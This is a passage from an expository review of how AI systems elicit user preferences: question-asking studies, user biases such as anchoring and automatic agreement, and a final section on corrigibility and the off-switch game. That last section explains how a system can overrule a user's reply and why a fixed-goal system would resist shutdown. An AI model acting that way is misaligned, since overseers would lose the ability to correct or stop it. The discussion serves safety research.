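4. After five minutes, the program gives the model the transcript and a new case, and asks for the probability that the user would say yes to it.

The study tested three kinds of question. In one version the model made up examples for the user to judge, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in the third it asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the user enjoys and why.

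The 388 participants were real people, and each used one method on one task. The first task was to predict which of 16 articles a participant would want to read, the second in which of 28 situations they would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and the third which of 54 strings of text they would accept as email addresses. A mid-2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and made the predictions. The main comparison group spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, two more groups labeled real articles chosen either at random or by active learning.

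When the model gives an 80% probability that a participant will like an article, it scores 0.8 if she does and 0.2 if she doesn't. Li, Tamkin and colleagues measured how far the average score had risen after each minute of questioning, then took the area under the resulting curve. A method that raises the score by 0.1 in the first minute therefore does much better than one that takes all five minutes to raise it by the same amount.

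On this measure, open-ended questions did better than the written paragraph for articles and emails, and better than both ways of labeling examples for articles. On the moral task, they only matched the written paragraph. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

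Part of the advantage of the model's questions was speed. They generally still led on the score reached after five minutes, but the lead was not always statistically significant. For emails, the written paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than knowing nothing about the participant. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Open-ended questions may therefore have beaten the paragraphs on that task partly because the paragraphs made predictions worse. Only the version with made-up examples was significantly better on emails than knowing nothing about the participant.

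The tie on the moral task may have occurred because people find it easier to describe their views on stealing bread than their taste in reading, which would leave less for questions to add. People who wrote about theft rated how well they had covered the important issues at 5.4 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterward. For articles, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9. But with about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

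Prompted models can also generate poor questions. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Mixtral, an open model, one participant mentioned that he loved post-apocalyptic fiction. More than ten questions later, the questions were still about that subject. When he asked to talk about running instead, the next question was whether he had read about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic world. Mixtral still did about as well as GPT-4 overall.

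### When asking makes the answer worse

The GATE participants judged a system that only had to learn about them. PrefDisco's models also had to solve a problem, and asking questions often did not help them. Li and colleagues ran each of the 21 models in three conditions: with no information about the user, with instructions to ask about the user's preferences, and with those preferences supplied in full. They used ten sets of problems, from competition mathematics to social situations, with 1,000 combinations of problem and simulated user in each.

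In 61 of the 210 pairings of a model with a problem set (29%), the model's answers suited the user less well after it had asked her questions than when it knew nothing about her. OpenAI's o3 did worst on logic problems, where asking questions lowered its score by half as much as knowing the user's preferences would have raised it. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini improved on all ten sets.

Some answers also became wrong. Average accuracy was 65.2% when the models had no information about preferences, 61.8% when they were given the preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask for them. Two thirds of the loss came from having to meet the preferences and one third from having to ask. A model that can solve a problem with calculus may fail when it has to explain the answer to someone who has never studied calculus. On one set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 12 points.

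Models that asked more questions tended to suit their users better. But when Li and colleagues made the models ask two, four or eight questions, the extra questions improved the results on social problems and worsened the results on mathematical and scientific ones. For mathematical and scientific problems, it might work better to have the model solve the problem first and adapt the explanation afterwards, though they didn't test this.

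Language models acted as both the users and the graders in this study. Another model decided which attributes were relevant to each user, and three human annotators who checked a sample of those decisions agreed only moderately with one another. The 29% figure is therefore rough, but the finding that asking can backfire doesn't depend on its exact value.

### Turning the conversation into rules

When a long transcript serves as the preference model, the language model has to infer the same preferences from it for every new task, and the user can't easily check what it has inferred. CLIPR, a system by Hyk and Saisubramanian, uses the conversation only to write a short list of rules about the person, which it keeps.

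The language model starts with some example tasks and their possible actions, without being told which action the user would prefer. It looks for ways in which the actions differ, such as hot or cold drinks, and drops those that the conversation has already settled. It then asks about one that remains. When the model judges that it has enough information, or reaches the limit on questions, it writes rules describing the user's preferences. Basing the questions on choices the model will have to make gives some protection against irrelevant questions.

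Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with GATE on three sets of household tasks, with a language model simulating the user. CLIPR chose the preferred action 83% of the time on kitchen tasks, compared with 64% for GATE. The figures were 48% and 34% for tidying a house, and 67% and 60% for fetching objects. Rules written by one language model often worked when another model applied them, sometimes better than the second model's own rules. A user who switches assistants could therefore transfer her preferences as a page of text.

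Their study with 30 people gave a more mixed result. GATE, which kept the whole conversation, was right 70% of the time on familiar kitchen tasks, well behind CLIPR, but it nearly caught up on new kinds of task, including some unrelated to kitchens. CLIPR could also ask the participant for clarification when its accuracy dropped, whereas GATE could not, so some of CLIPR's lead may come from the extra questions. Another advantage of the rules is that people can read them. All but one participant agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

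### Training a model to ask

Instructing a language model to ask good questions doesn't teach it which questions are good. To learn that, it needs practice conversations, each scored on its outcome. STaR-GATE (Andukuri et al., 2024) was an early method of this kind. One language model questions a simulated user about a task, and another, which is given the user's preferences, writes an ideal response. The method keeps the conversations that make the ideal response most likely, trains the questioner on them and repeats the process.

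Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, borrowed an idea from image generators. A diffusion model learns to produce pictures by adding noise to real ones step by step and learning to reverse each step. They did the same with descriptions of people's taste in films:

1. A language model takes a complete profile, based on a person's film ratings, and sorts its contents from general to specific.
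2. It writes a question that would reveal each item.
3. The program deletes the items one at a time, the most specific first. In one example it deletes a lack of interest in animated musicals first and the person's favorite genres last.
4. The questioner learns to reverse this. From each incomplete profile, it has to produce the question that would restore the item deleted last.

The questioner is Gemma, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, trained for this task. It starts with an empty profile and asks about genres before directors. In tests, it asked a simulated user up to ten questions, and the resulting profile was compared with the true one using ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68.

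A simulated user answered all of these questions. It had learned from the same generated questions as the questioner, which probably made the test easier. The training also rewards a complete profile, whether or not the details would change which film the system recommends. This reward is closer to information gain than to the value of information, as the last section used those terms.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) come closer to rewarding the result in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. Their assistant helps people describe a picture for an image generator to produce. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into details and hid between one and 15 of them. A language model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, a small model (Qwen3-8B), could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only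 what was asked. The assistant then wrote its own full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that the description contained.

For each request, the assistant held 32 practice conversations. Training made the assistant's choices in a conversation more likely if that conversation scored above the average of the 32, and less likely if it scored below. For example, if the average conversation recovers 40% of the hidden details, one that recovers 60% gets a credit of 0.2, and one that recovers 30% gets a penalty of 0.1. Nearly every conversation recovers the details that the assistant can guess without asking, so those details earn almost no credit, and the credit goes mainly to questions that brought out something new.

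When the assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, training raised the share of details it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it could ask nothing, the trained model recovered 14% and the untrained one 15%, so training improved its questions but not its guesses. When the trained model could decide when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't help, even in tests with other impatient users.

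M R and colleagues then tested the assistant on 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They did this six times, three with the trained model and three with the untrained one.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
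| Words exchanged in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Rise in similarity between the text and a full description of the photograph | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Rise in similarity between the generated picture and the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People answered fewer questions and got closer to the photograph, though both the questions and their replies were longer. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn from simulated users how to question real ones. The gains are small on a similarity scale where identical items score 1, and nobody asked participants whether they preferred the results. The task also favored asking questions, because participants could see the photograph throughout and so always knew the answer. Someone designing a poster from scratch may not know what she wants in the corner until she sees something there.

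### Adding an explicit preference model

In the third design, a language model handles the conversation and a separate program tracks what the user wants. The language model turns the user's reply into evidence, the program updates its probabilities and picks what to ask about, and the language model words the question. GUIDE, the investment adviser mentioned earlier, works this way, as does PEBOL, a recommender by Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024). According to Montazeralghaem and colleagues, PEBOL uses a language tool that tests whether one text implies another, together with standard statistical rules for choosing what to ask about. One of these rules, Thompson sampling, draws a set of tastes at random from the current probabilities and picks the item that would suit them best. Because the draw is random, the rule sometimes picks items that the system has little evidence about.

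The main benefit is that the designer can allow for mistakes. In the GATE experiments, one participant answered no when the model asked whether an email address should contain a period after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". She may have slipped, or she may have meant that the period was optional. GPT-4o, given her transcript, predicted that she would reject the address. Suppose a program started with a 95% probability that she would accept it, and its response model assumed that people who accept such addresses answer no to that question 10% of the time, and people who reject them 90% of the time. After her no, the probability would still be 68%, so the program would correctly predict yes. (The older GPT-4 also got it right, without any explicit model.)

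For other problems, a constraint solver is more suitable. This is a program that searches systematically for options that meet a list of conditions and can prove that none exists. Suppose the user wants a water tank that holds 300 litres, fits under a window and is within her budget, but hasn't said whether she cares more about price or color. The language model would translate her request into conditions, and the solver would then find one of three things:

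- The same tank is best whichever she cares about more, so the system should recommend it without asking.
- The best tank depends on which she cares about more, so the system should ask.
- No tank meets the conditions. Nothing she says about price and color will help, so the system should suggest the smallest change that would, such as a slightly larger budget.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, use this rule to test whether language models can tell the three situations apart on their own. They wrote 4,320 problems about choosing flats, scheduling meetings, sharing out objects and matching pairs, and used an exact solver to find the right response to each. There was no real or simulated user, because each problem stated all the relevant facts. The problems came in pairs that looked alike, but the model should act in one and ask or suggest a change in the other.

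GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 93% of the time and was right on both problems in 86% of pairs. When it should have acted, it failed to do so 14% of the time, but when it should have asked or suggested a change, it was wrong less than 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same tendency, with error rates of 22% and 4%. Both models usually noticed that something was missing, but they were worse at noticing when it didn't matter.

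This looks like the opposite of PrefDisco's finding that models ask too little. The models in PrefDisco were older, but the tests also differ. PrefDisco required models to come up with their own questions, whereas Li, Lin and colleagues listed the possible responses and made asking or suggesting a change correct half the time, which may have encouraged models to do so. These results are not a sound basis for saying that language models in general ask too much or too little. Designers need to measure this in their own systems, and a test made up only of unclear requests would not detect unnecessary questions.

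The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When Li, Lin and colleagues spelled out what each response had to contain and asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference, Astra was right on both problems in 95% of pairs. Claude's rate rose from 74% to 89%. Reminding the models that they could ask or suggest a change had little further effect. A solver would also check the best option under each preference, which may explain why asking the models to list these options helped.

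A solver would do that check without errors, but it would solve whatever problem the language model had given it. If the user says "around £150" and the model records this as a strict limit, the solver may correctly report that no tank qualifies when she would have paid £155. Li, Lin and colleagues' test doesn't cover this translation step, because their problems already stated the conditions. One safeguard is to show the user the translation. Holter and colleagues' system turns a description such as "original" into short programs that score each text, and displays the scores so the user can accept, reject or change them. This works best if the user is willing to inspect them, which is more likely for someone ranking 200 essays than for someone buying a tank.

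### Controls the user sets and preferences the system learns

Commercial assistants already contain parts of such a loop. Developers can set how much effort OpenAI's reasoning models put into an answer. ChatGPT's deep research feature, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025, usually asks a few questions before it starts a report that may take half an hour. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT offered a button to get a quick answer while the model was still reasoning.

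These are controls that let the user say what she wants for this request, so the system doesn't have to infer anything about her. The launch version of GPT-5 also had a part that learned, which OpenAI described as a router that sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned for longer. The router based its choice partly on the complexity of the request and on phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said that it kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct.

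Training of this kind combines the behavior of many people, so it mostly improves a rule that everyone shares. For example, the model can learn that users tend to want more reasoning for tax questions than for recipes. The calculator, by contrast, learns about one particular user when it estimates *k*, such as that the user is always in a hurry.

The same button can both stop the calculation and provide evidence about *k*. Suppose someone using the slow calculator presses "answer now" after 12.5 seconds. The best stopping time was 25·*k*^(2/3) seconds, so if she pressed at exactly the right moment for her, *k* is about 0.35. The calculator could use that as a starting estimate for her next sum. But she may have pressed only because the phone rang, so it should treat the press as a clear instruction to stop but only weak evidence of how long she will want to wait next time.

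With a control, the user knows what she has set and can change it, but she has to know the right setting in advance. That is hard if she has never seen the difference between low and high effort on her own questions. A learned preference spares her the choice, but it can be wrong without her noticing. A reasonable compromise is for the system to learn a default, display it, and let her override it.

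### Asking first or drafting first

A language model can also skip the questions, write a draft and let the user correct it. Whether this is better depends largely on the consequences of a wrong draft. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of guessing correctly what the user wants, and a question would settle the matter but take her 15 seconds. If a short email takes 10 seconds to write and 20 to read, a wrong draft wastes 30 seconds. With a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected waste is 9 seconds, so the model should write the email without asking. If the task is a report that takes 20 minutes to produce and two minutes to recognise as useless, the expected waste is over six minutes, and the model should ask. The case for asking is stronger if the model would be taking an action that the user can't undo, such as sending the email.

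Hyk and Saisubramanian's study with 30 people comes closest to a direct comparison of asking first and acting first. The two systems that asked questions first, CLIPR and GATE, chose the preferred action more often than CIPHER, which acts first and learns from corrections. Participants also found that CLIPR took less effort than CIPHER. But each task was a choice from a short list of actions, so a correction revealed little more than which action was right. Editing a page of text can reveal several preferences at once, and the user often has to make the edits anyway.

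People's difficulty in describing what they want can be a reason either to ask questions or to show a draft. In the image study by M R and colleagues, participants left details out of their requests even though they could see the photograph, and good questions recovered some of those details. In the GATE study, participants who wrote about their taste in articles realised how much they had left out only when they saw real articles. A question helps with things the user knows but hasn't thought to mention. If she doesn't yet know what she wants, a draft gives her something to react to.

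The model can give a quick draft based on its best guess, state the assumption that matters most and ask about it in the same message: "About 250 litres, assuming you want to know what size of tank to buy. Or do you already have one?" If the guess was right, the user has her answer and can ignore the question. If not, she can correct it in a few words before the model spends ten minutes on the wrong calculation.

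## When the user's replies mislead

The slow calculator's response model allows for slips. A user with *k* = 8, who loses 8 points for every percentage point of error, sometimes presses yes by accident, and a few more replies usually correct the error. Other mistakes bias every reply in the same direction. If the first figure on the screen biases her judgement upward, or she presses yes whenever a question interrupts her, further replies only increase the probability that the calculator assigns to the wrong *k*.

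### Anchoring on the first number

People's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* recounts an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which participants watched a wheel of numbers stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A meta-analysis cited in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* found a large average effect of nearly 0.9 standard deviations across 2,131 measured effects.

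Anchoring also affects judgments that have no right answer, such as how much a user likes a song. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review experiments in which researchers raised or lowered the rating that a recommender predicted for each user. A change of one star in the prediction moved the user's own rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. Ratings shifted even when people rated a joke or a TV show right after experiencing it, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation. An extra star in the prediction also raised the price people would pay for a song by almost 20%. In the original experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the effect grew in proportion to the change in the prediction and depended on how reliable the system seemed.

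When a system learns from ratings that users give after seeing its predictions, anchoring makes wrong predictions look more accurate than they are. Suppose a recommender predicts four stars for a film that the user would otherwise have given three. After seeing the prediction, she gives it 3.35, so the system records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1 and then learns from the inflated rating. According to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, such ratings make later recommendations worse.

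The calculator can anchor its user in the same way. Suppose she would have asked for an error of 1%, but she sees an answer with a 4% error first and then says that 2% would do. A common measure called the weight of advice compares how far she moved with how far she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement) = (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33.

A weight of 0 means she ignored the figure, and 1 means she adopted it. If her *k* is 8, stopping at 2% instead of 1% raises her loss from 12 to 17 points.

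*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found an average weight of about 0.3 for people in general and 0.54 for general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Following the AI was often sensible, since it made the experts more accurate overall. The calculator's 4%, however, only measures how far the computation has got. It contains no information about how much error she can tolerate, so any influence it has on her tolerance is a bias.

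Once she has seen the 4%, nobody can find out what she would have said without it. But a designer can measure how much the first value affects replies on average by varying it. The calculator could show a random half of users a first answer with a 4% error and the rest one with a 3% error, then ask everyone what error they would accept. If users give the error shown an average weight of 0.33, the second group's average reply will be about 0.33 percentage points lower. The calculator can then correct for this effect by subtracting a third of the error shown from the user's reply and dividing the result by two thirds. For the user above, this gives (2 − 1.33)/0.67, or 1%.

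The remedy has drawbacks. People in the 3% group wait 11 seconds for a first answer instead of 6, and measuring a gap of a third of a point takes many users. The correction is also an average, so it overcorrects for anyone who ignored the display.

Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of showing a predicted rating. Graphical displays reduced the bias, but none of the seven removed it. Lists of recommended items without ratings caused no detectable bias. The calculator could therefore ask about her tolerance before it shows any error, but she might find that harder to answer without a figure in front of her.

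### Pressing yes to end the interruption

Pressing yes is often the quickest way to dismiss a question, and if pressing no brings up another one, users will soon learn to press yes just to get back to what they were doing. Microsoft warns designers that eliciting preferences distracts users from their goals, and advises keeping it short and, if possible, optional.

Of the two questions the slow calculator evaluated, "Would 2% do?" was the better. In the calculator's response model, most users with *k* = 1/8 or *k* = 1 press yes, but only 10% of users with *k* = 8 do. If everyone presses yes, the calculator still uses this model to interpret the reply. It lowers its probability of *k* = 8 from 33% to 6% and stops after about 24 seconds for all three kinds of user.

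| What happens | Loss for *k* = 1/8 | Loss for *k* = 1 | Loss for *k* = 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator never asks | 2.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 6.30 |
| It asks, and users reply as the model assumes | 1.4 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 5.83 |
| It asks, and everyone presses yes | 1.2 | 3.0 | 17.3 | 7.16 |

The early stop slightly helps the first two kinds of user, but users with *k* = 8 lose about 4 points more than they would without the question. The calculator can't detect this from its own estimates, which put the expected loss after a yes at only 2.90 points.

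The harm comes from a response model that treats the yes as a sincere answer. If the model accounted for everyone pressing yes, the reply would leave the calculator's probabilities unchanged. The calculator would run for 52 seconds, with the same expected loss of 6.30 as before, and the question would waste only a moment of the user's time.

In practice, perhaps only some users agree automatically. Suppose 30% do, and the rest reply as in the model. A calculator that allows for this runs for 38 seconds after a yes and has an average loss of 6.08, compared with 6.23 for one that doesn't. Once more than about 35% of users agree automatically, asking without allowing for it is worse than never asking.

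A designer might notice the problem when 70% of users say yes and the response model predicted 57%, but the higher rate could also mean that fewer users need precision than the designer assumed. Reversing the question helps to distinguish these explanations. The calculator asks half of its users "Would 2% do?" and the other half "Do you need better than 2%?" A user who considers the question should say yes to one of these questions and no to the other, so the two rates should add up to 100%. If they are 70% and 60%, the extra 30% is the share of users who press yes whatever the question.

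This assumes that the two wordings are exact opposites, which they may not be. *Ok Google* describes an old experiment in which researchers asked some people whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. The share who would not allow the speeches differed from the share who would forbid them, and a later replication project got the same result. Part of any excess could therefore come from the wording.

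Making every reply equally quick would also help. "Use this" and "keep going" can each take one press and lead to no further questions. A third button, "not now", lets a busy user leave without judging the answer, and the calculator can treat that press as no information about *k*. The designer will get fewer replies about the answer, but a larger share of them will reflect what users think of it.

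### Errors the user cannot see

A user can't tell from the figure "250 litres" whether the true amount is 255 or 310. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) tested how well people notice such errors by giving students an on-screen calculator that secretly changed some answers. In the first study, it added 15% to the answers to two of the six problems. One was 1994 − 1942, for which the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Some students saw this problem as a question about a grandmother's age. Only 21% of the students who used the calculator showed suspicion, either by repeating the calculation or by entering the right answer themselves. On the other problem, 6,766 ÷ 12, 7% did.

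In the second study, the calculator added 120% to its answers, which made the grandmother 114. Suspicion rose to 61% on her age but only 15% on the division, although that answer was also more than twice the correct one. Students who were better with numbers noticed errors more often. Students also noticed more often when the problem described a real situation, but only with the larger errors. A four-second delay before the answer made no difference in the first study, and a chance to win a gift card didn't raise suspicion in the third.

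Experts can miss errors too. In about 7% of cases in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, a wrong suggestion from the AI led experts to change a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

When the tank buyer accepts a 4% error, she is trusting both the figure and its error bound. If the bound is wrong, as a language model's stated margin may well be, her acceptance will not reveal the mistake. Likewise, in the earlier studies of partial database results, an analyst's satisfaction with an estimate is poor evidence that it was accurate.

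A designer can check whether users' acceptance is evidence of accuracy by finishing a sample of accepted calculations in the background. If users accept answers that turn out to be 10% wrong as often as answers that are 1% wrong, it isn't. The check takes extra computing but none of the user's time.

The display can also show the effect of the error instead of its size: "You need between 240 and 260 litres, so a 200-litre tank is too small." The buyer may not know what a 4% error means in practice, but she knows which tanks are for sale. The calculator needs the tank sizes to produce this message, which may require another question. The message may also be wrong if the error bound is wrong.

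### Fatigue and effort

As users tire, they may give shorter replies, accept defaults or stop reading the question. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, asked 41 people to rate 30 songs and 30 pictures of famous people, which took about half an hour. Each item required a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a neutral rating. Participants could then add a rating out of six stars, then an emotion shown on an adjustable cartoon face, then some text. On a scale from 1 (only the required rating) to 4 (all the way to text), the average level of detail fell from 1.9 in the first half to 1.8 in the second. The drop is small, but the measure would not detect people who kept rating but stopped paying attention.

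Repeating a question can reveal some of that inattention. If a user slips 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, her two replies will differ 18% of the time. With a 20% slip rate, they will differ 32% of the time. The designer can therefore work out the slip rate from how often the replies differ, and see whether it rises toward the end of a session. The calculator also needs the slip rate for its response model.

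However, repeating a question takes more time from someone who may already be tired, and she may just repeat her earlier answer from memory. Repetition also can't detect a steady bias, since someone who always presses yes is consistent. A better remedy for fatigue is usually to ask fewer questions. In the slow calculator example, a second question after "Would 2% do?" was worth only about three seconds of waiting.

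People do sometimes make an effort, though. In the rating experiment, most ratings included only the compulsory thumb, but participants gave more detail about songs and people they liked or disliked, and about things they owned. This suggests that a good time for the calculator to ask for more detail is after a no, when the user evidently has an opinion.

In another of Pommeranz and colleagues' experiments, 32 people, mostly students and researchers in information technology, stated their holiday preferences in eight different ways. They liked rating or ordering single features, such as the Alps or camping, and found it easy. Sorting 27 complete holidays took the most effort, and they liked it least. But they also liked two of the more demanding methods, the adjustable face and moving from one holiday to another by changing one feature at a time. This last method also showed that, for 34%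 of participants, the best and worst holidays had a feature in common. Their liking for that feature therefore depended on what came with it, which separate ratings would miss.

For the third study, eight people tried four prototypes of a program for choosing a job, then worked in groups to design their own. They wanted to see their interests, their detailed preferences and the matching jobs together, and to watch the jobs change as they adjusted the rest. They didn't want to fill in every preference from nothing. Pommeranz and colleagues drew four guidelines from the three studies:

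1. Let motivated users give more detail if they want to.
2. Consider emotional feedback as a way to collect that detail.
3. Show interests, preferences and outcomes in one place, with immediate feedback on how they affect each other.
4. Start from a profile of default preferences that the user can change.

The first guideline has good support. Support for the second is weaker, because holiday rankings computed from the emotional feedback matched people's preferences less well than those computed from ordinary ratings. The third and fourth rest mainly on the reactions of eight people who were filling in preferences for an imaginary 35-year-old father. Their reactions are evidence of what people like to use, but they can't show that these interfaces capture real preferences more accurately. The fourth guideline also conflicts with the advice on anchoring. A default saves the user effort, but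 it is the first value she sees, so it may pull her preferences toward the profile.

### Preferences formed while answering

Bias distorts a preference the user already has, but she may not have had one until the question made her think about it. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein hold that people construct many of their preferences during elicitation. On this view, someone who has never considered how exact a rainfall figure should be forms her tolerance when she reads "Would 2% do?", and the question's wording helps determine what it is.

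*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence for this view. People favor a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. Their preferences also vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Choosing an option can also make people like it more afterward and like the rejected option less. Pommeranz and colleagues cite an experiment in which this shift began while participants were still deciding.

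Decision analysts, who help people with difficult decisions by questioning them systematically, accept that the wording of a question affects the reply. But they hold that careful questions can recover preferences stable enough to act on. If two replies conflict, the analyst shows the person the conflict and lets her resolve it.

There is also evidence that people have some stable preferences. In the rating experiment, people's thumbs, stars and emotional ratings of the same item correlated at above 0.7, though they gave these ratings one after another and may have wanted to be consistent. The holiday experiment is more persuasive, because rankings computed from four kinds of input resembled the ranking each participant had made by hand. The rules CLIPR generated after questioning people also predicted most of their choices on new tasks. Even Kanwal and Tran, who favor the constructive view,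 report that choosing changes preferences mostly when they are weak or uncertain, and that abstract values such as security are relatively persistent.

The two views differ on what a loop does when it "refines" its preference model. If the preference already exists, each reply is a noisy measurement of it, and enough replies will bring the system close to the truth. If the first question creates the preference, later replies may simply repeat the first. Suppose the user answers yes to "Would 2% do?" on three separate sums. The calculator treats the replies as independent evidence and lowers the probability of *k* = 8 from 33% to about 0.1%. If the second and third replies merely repeated the first, the probability should stay at the 6% it reached after the first. If the first reply was arbitrary too, the probability should still be 33%.

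A preference model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. To check for this, a designer can give two random groups the same questions in a different order or wording and see whether their estimated preferences are similar. The designer can also ask the same people again a week later. These tests require extra participants or time.

If the results depend on the starting point, the system should treat the user's early replies as provisional. It can show her what those replies imply, invite her to change them, and give more weight to what she says after seeing some outcomes. Coactive Critiquing already allows this kind of revision, because users can name a new criterion when an answer makes them think of it.

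The two views are probably right about different preferences. The owner of a 255-litre tank needs to know whether the rainfall is above or below 255 litres, however the calculator words its question. How much she minds waiting is more likely to depend on the wording, and her preferences about a decision she has never faced before, such as how to lay out a garden, are even more likely to. A system that keeps asking about such decisions may change what she wants as well as measure it.

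### Asking about consequences and making a yes easy to undo

The calculator can ask the user what she is going to do ("Will you order parts from this number?") instead of what error she would accept. She usually knows whether she is about to place an order, but she may have to invent a tolerance. The question also contains no percentage that could anchor her answer.

Automatic agreement does less harm here, because the calculator keeps going after a yes. Suppose this question is exactly as informative as "Would 2% do?", with the replies reversed. If everyone presses yes, the calculator runs for 81 seconds for every user, and the average loss is 6.61 points. That is worse than never asking but better than 7.16 points, and most users lose time instead of accuracy.

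The drawback is that the calculator has to convert her plan into a value of *k*. An order for screws and an order for a made-to-measure steel beam need different precision, and a yes doesn't distinguish them. She may also not have decided yet, or may not want to tell a calculator what she is buying.

The designer can also accept that some yeses will be wrong and make them easy to undo. After the user presses yes, the calculator can keep computing in the background and show a "more exact" button beside the answer. Suppose again that everyone says yes to "Would 2% do?" and the calculator shows its answer after 24 seconds. If half of the users with *k* = 8 immediately realise their mistake and wait until 100 seconds have passed, the average loss falls from 7.16 to 6.28, about the same as never asking. Each reversal is also evidence that the earlier yes was probably wrong, which helps the designer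 correct the response model.

The button takes some extra computing and almost none of the user's time, but it helps only if she notices the problem before she acts. Most students in LaCour and colleagues' study didn't notice an error of 15%, and a more exact figure is little use to someone who has already installed the wrong tank. When the next step is hard to reverse, the calculator should ask the user about that step before it stops computing.

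## Keeping the system correctable by its user

When the user accepts the slow calculator's 4% answer after six seconds, the calculator is still set to run for about 24 seconds in total. From her side, this overrules her decision. Her reply only changes the calculator's prediction of her loss, and the calculator acts on that prediction rather than on the reply itself.

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A preference elicitation loop seems likely to be corrigible while it still relies on people's answers, but this is harder to maintain once it predicts that their answers will add no information.

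### A goal that only the user knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game for a human and a robot that researchers now call an assistance game. It works like this:

1. Chance sets the starting state of the world and a parameter *θ*, which describes what the human values.
2. The human sees *θ*. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
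3. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and then see what the other did.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and *θ*.

The calculator's loop has the same form, with the user's *k* as *θ* and her loss as a negative reward. Because the players share one reward, the human does better by teaching and the robot by learning, though the rules don't explicitly require either.

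Older methods infer a person's goal by watching her and assuming that she acts as well as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that a robot copying the goal behind someone's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself, and that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it.

In one of their examples, a human makes two office supplies and then a robot makes many more. The robot can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she should make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that sees this learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values them almost equally and makes 50 of each, she loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

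*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which the players take turns. In this version, the robot should interpret the human's action in light of her whole policy, which includes what she would have done in every other case. So if the user always presses yes, a yes gives the calculator no information about *k*.

### Why uncertainty protects the off switch

A system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, *U*. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

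Suppose a shopping program could order a water tank for a user. There is an 80% chance that the tank is right, which is worth 5 points to her, and a 20% chance that it is wrong, which loses her 15. Ordering at once is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1 point on average. If the program waits for her approval, and she allows the order only when the tank is right, the average is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points.

Waiting can never be worse than the alternatives if she always decides correctly, because

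E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of letting her choose after she knows the facts. The right side is the value of the robot's own best choice now. The two are equal only if the robot is already sure whether the action is good or bad. The same reasoning shows that the expected value of information is never negative. The argument also requires her decision to depend on *U*. The robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning that might switch it off, because lightning doesn't depend on *U*.

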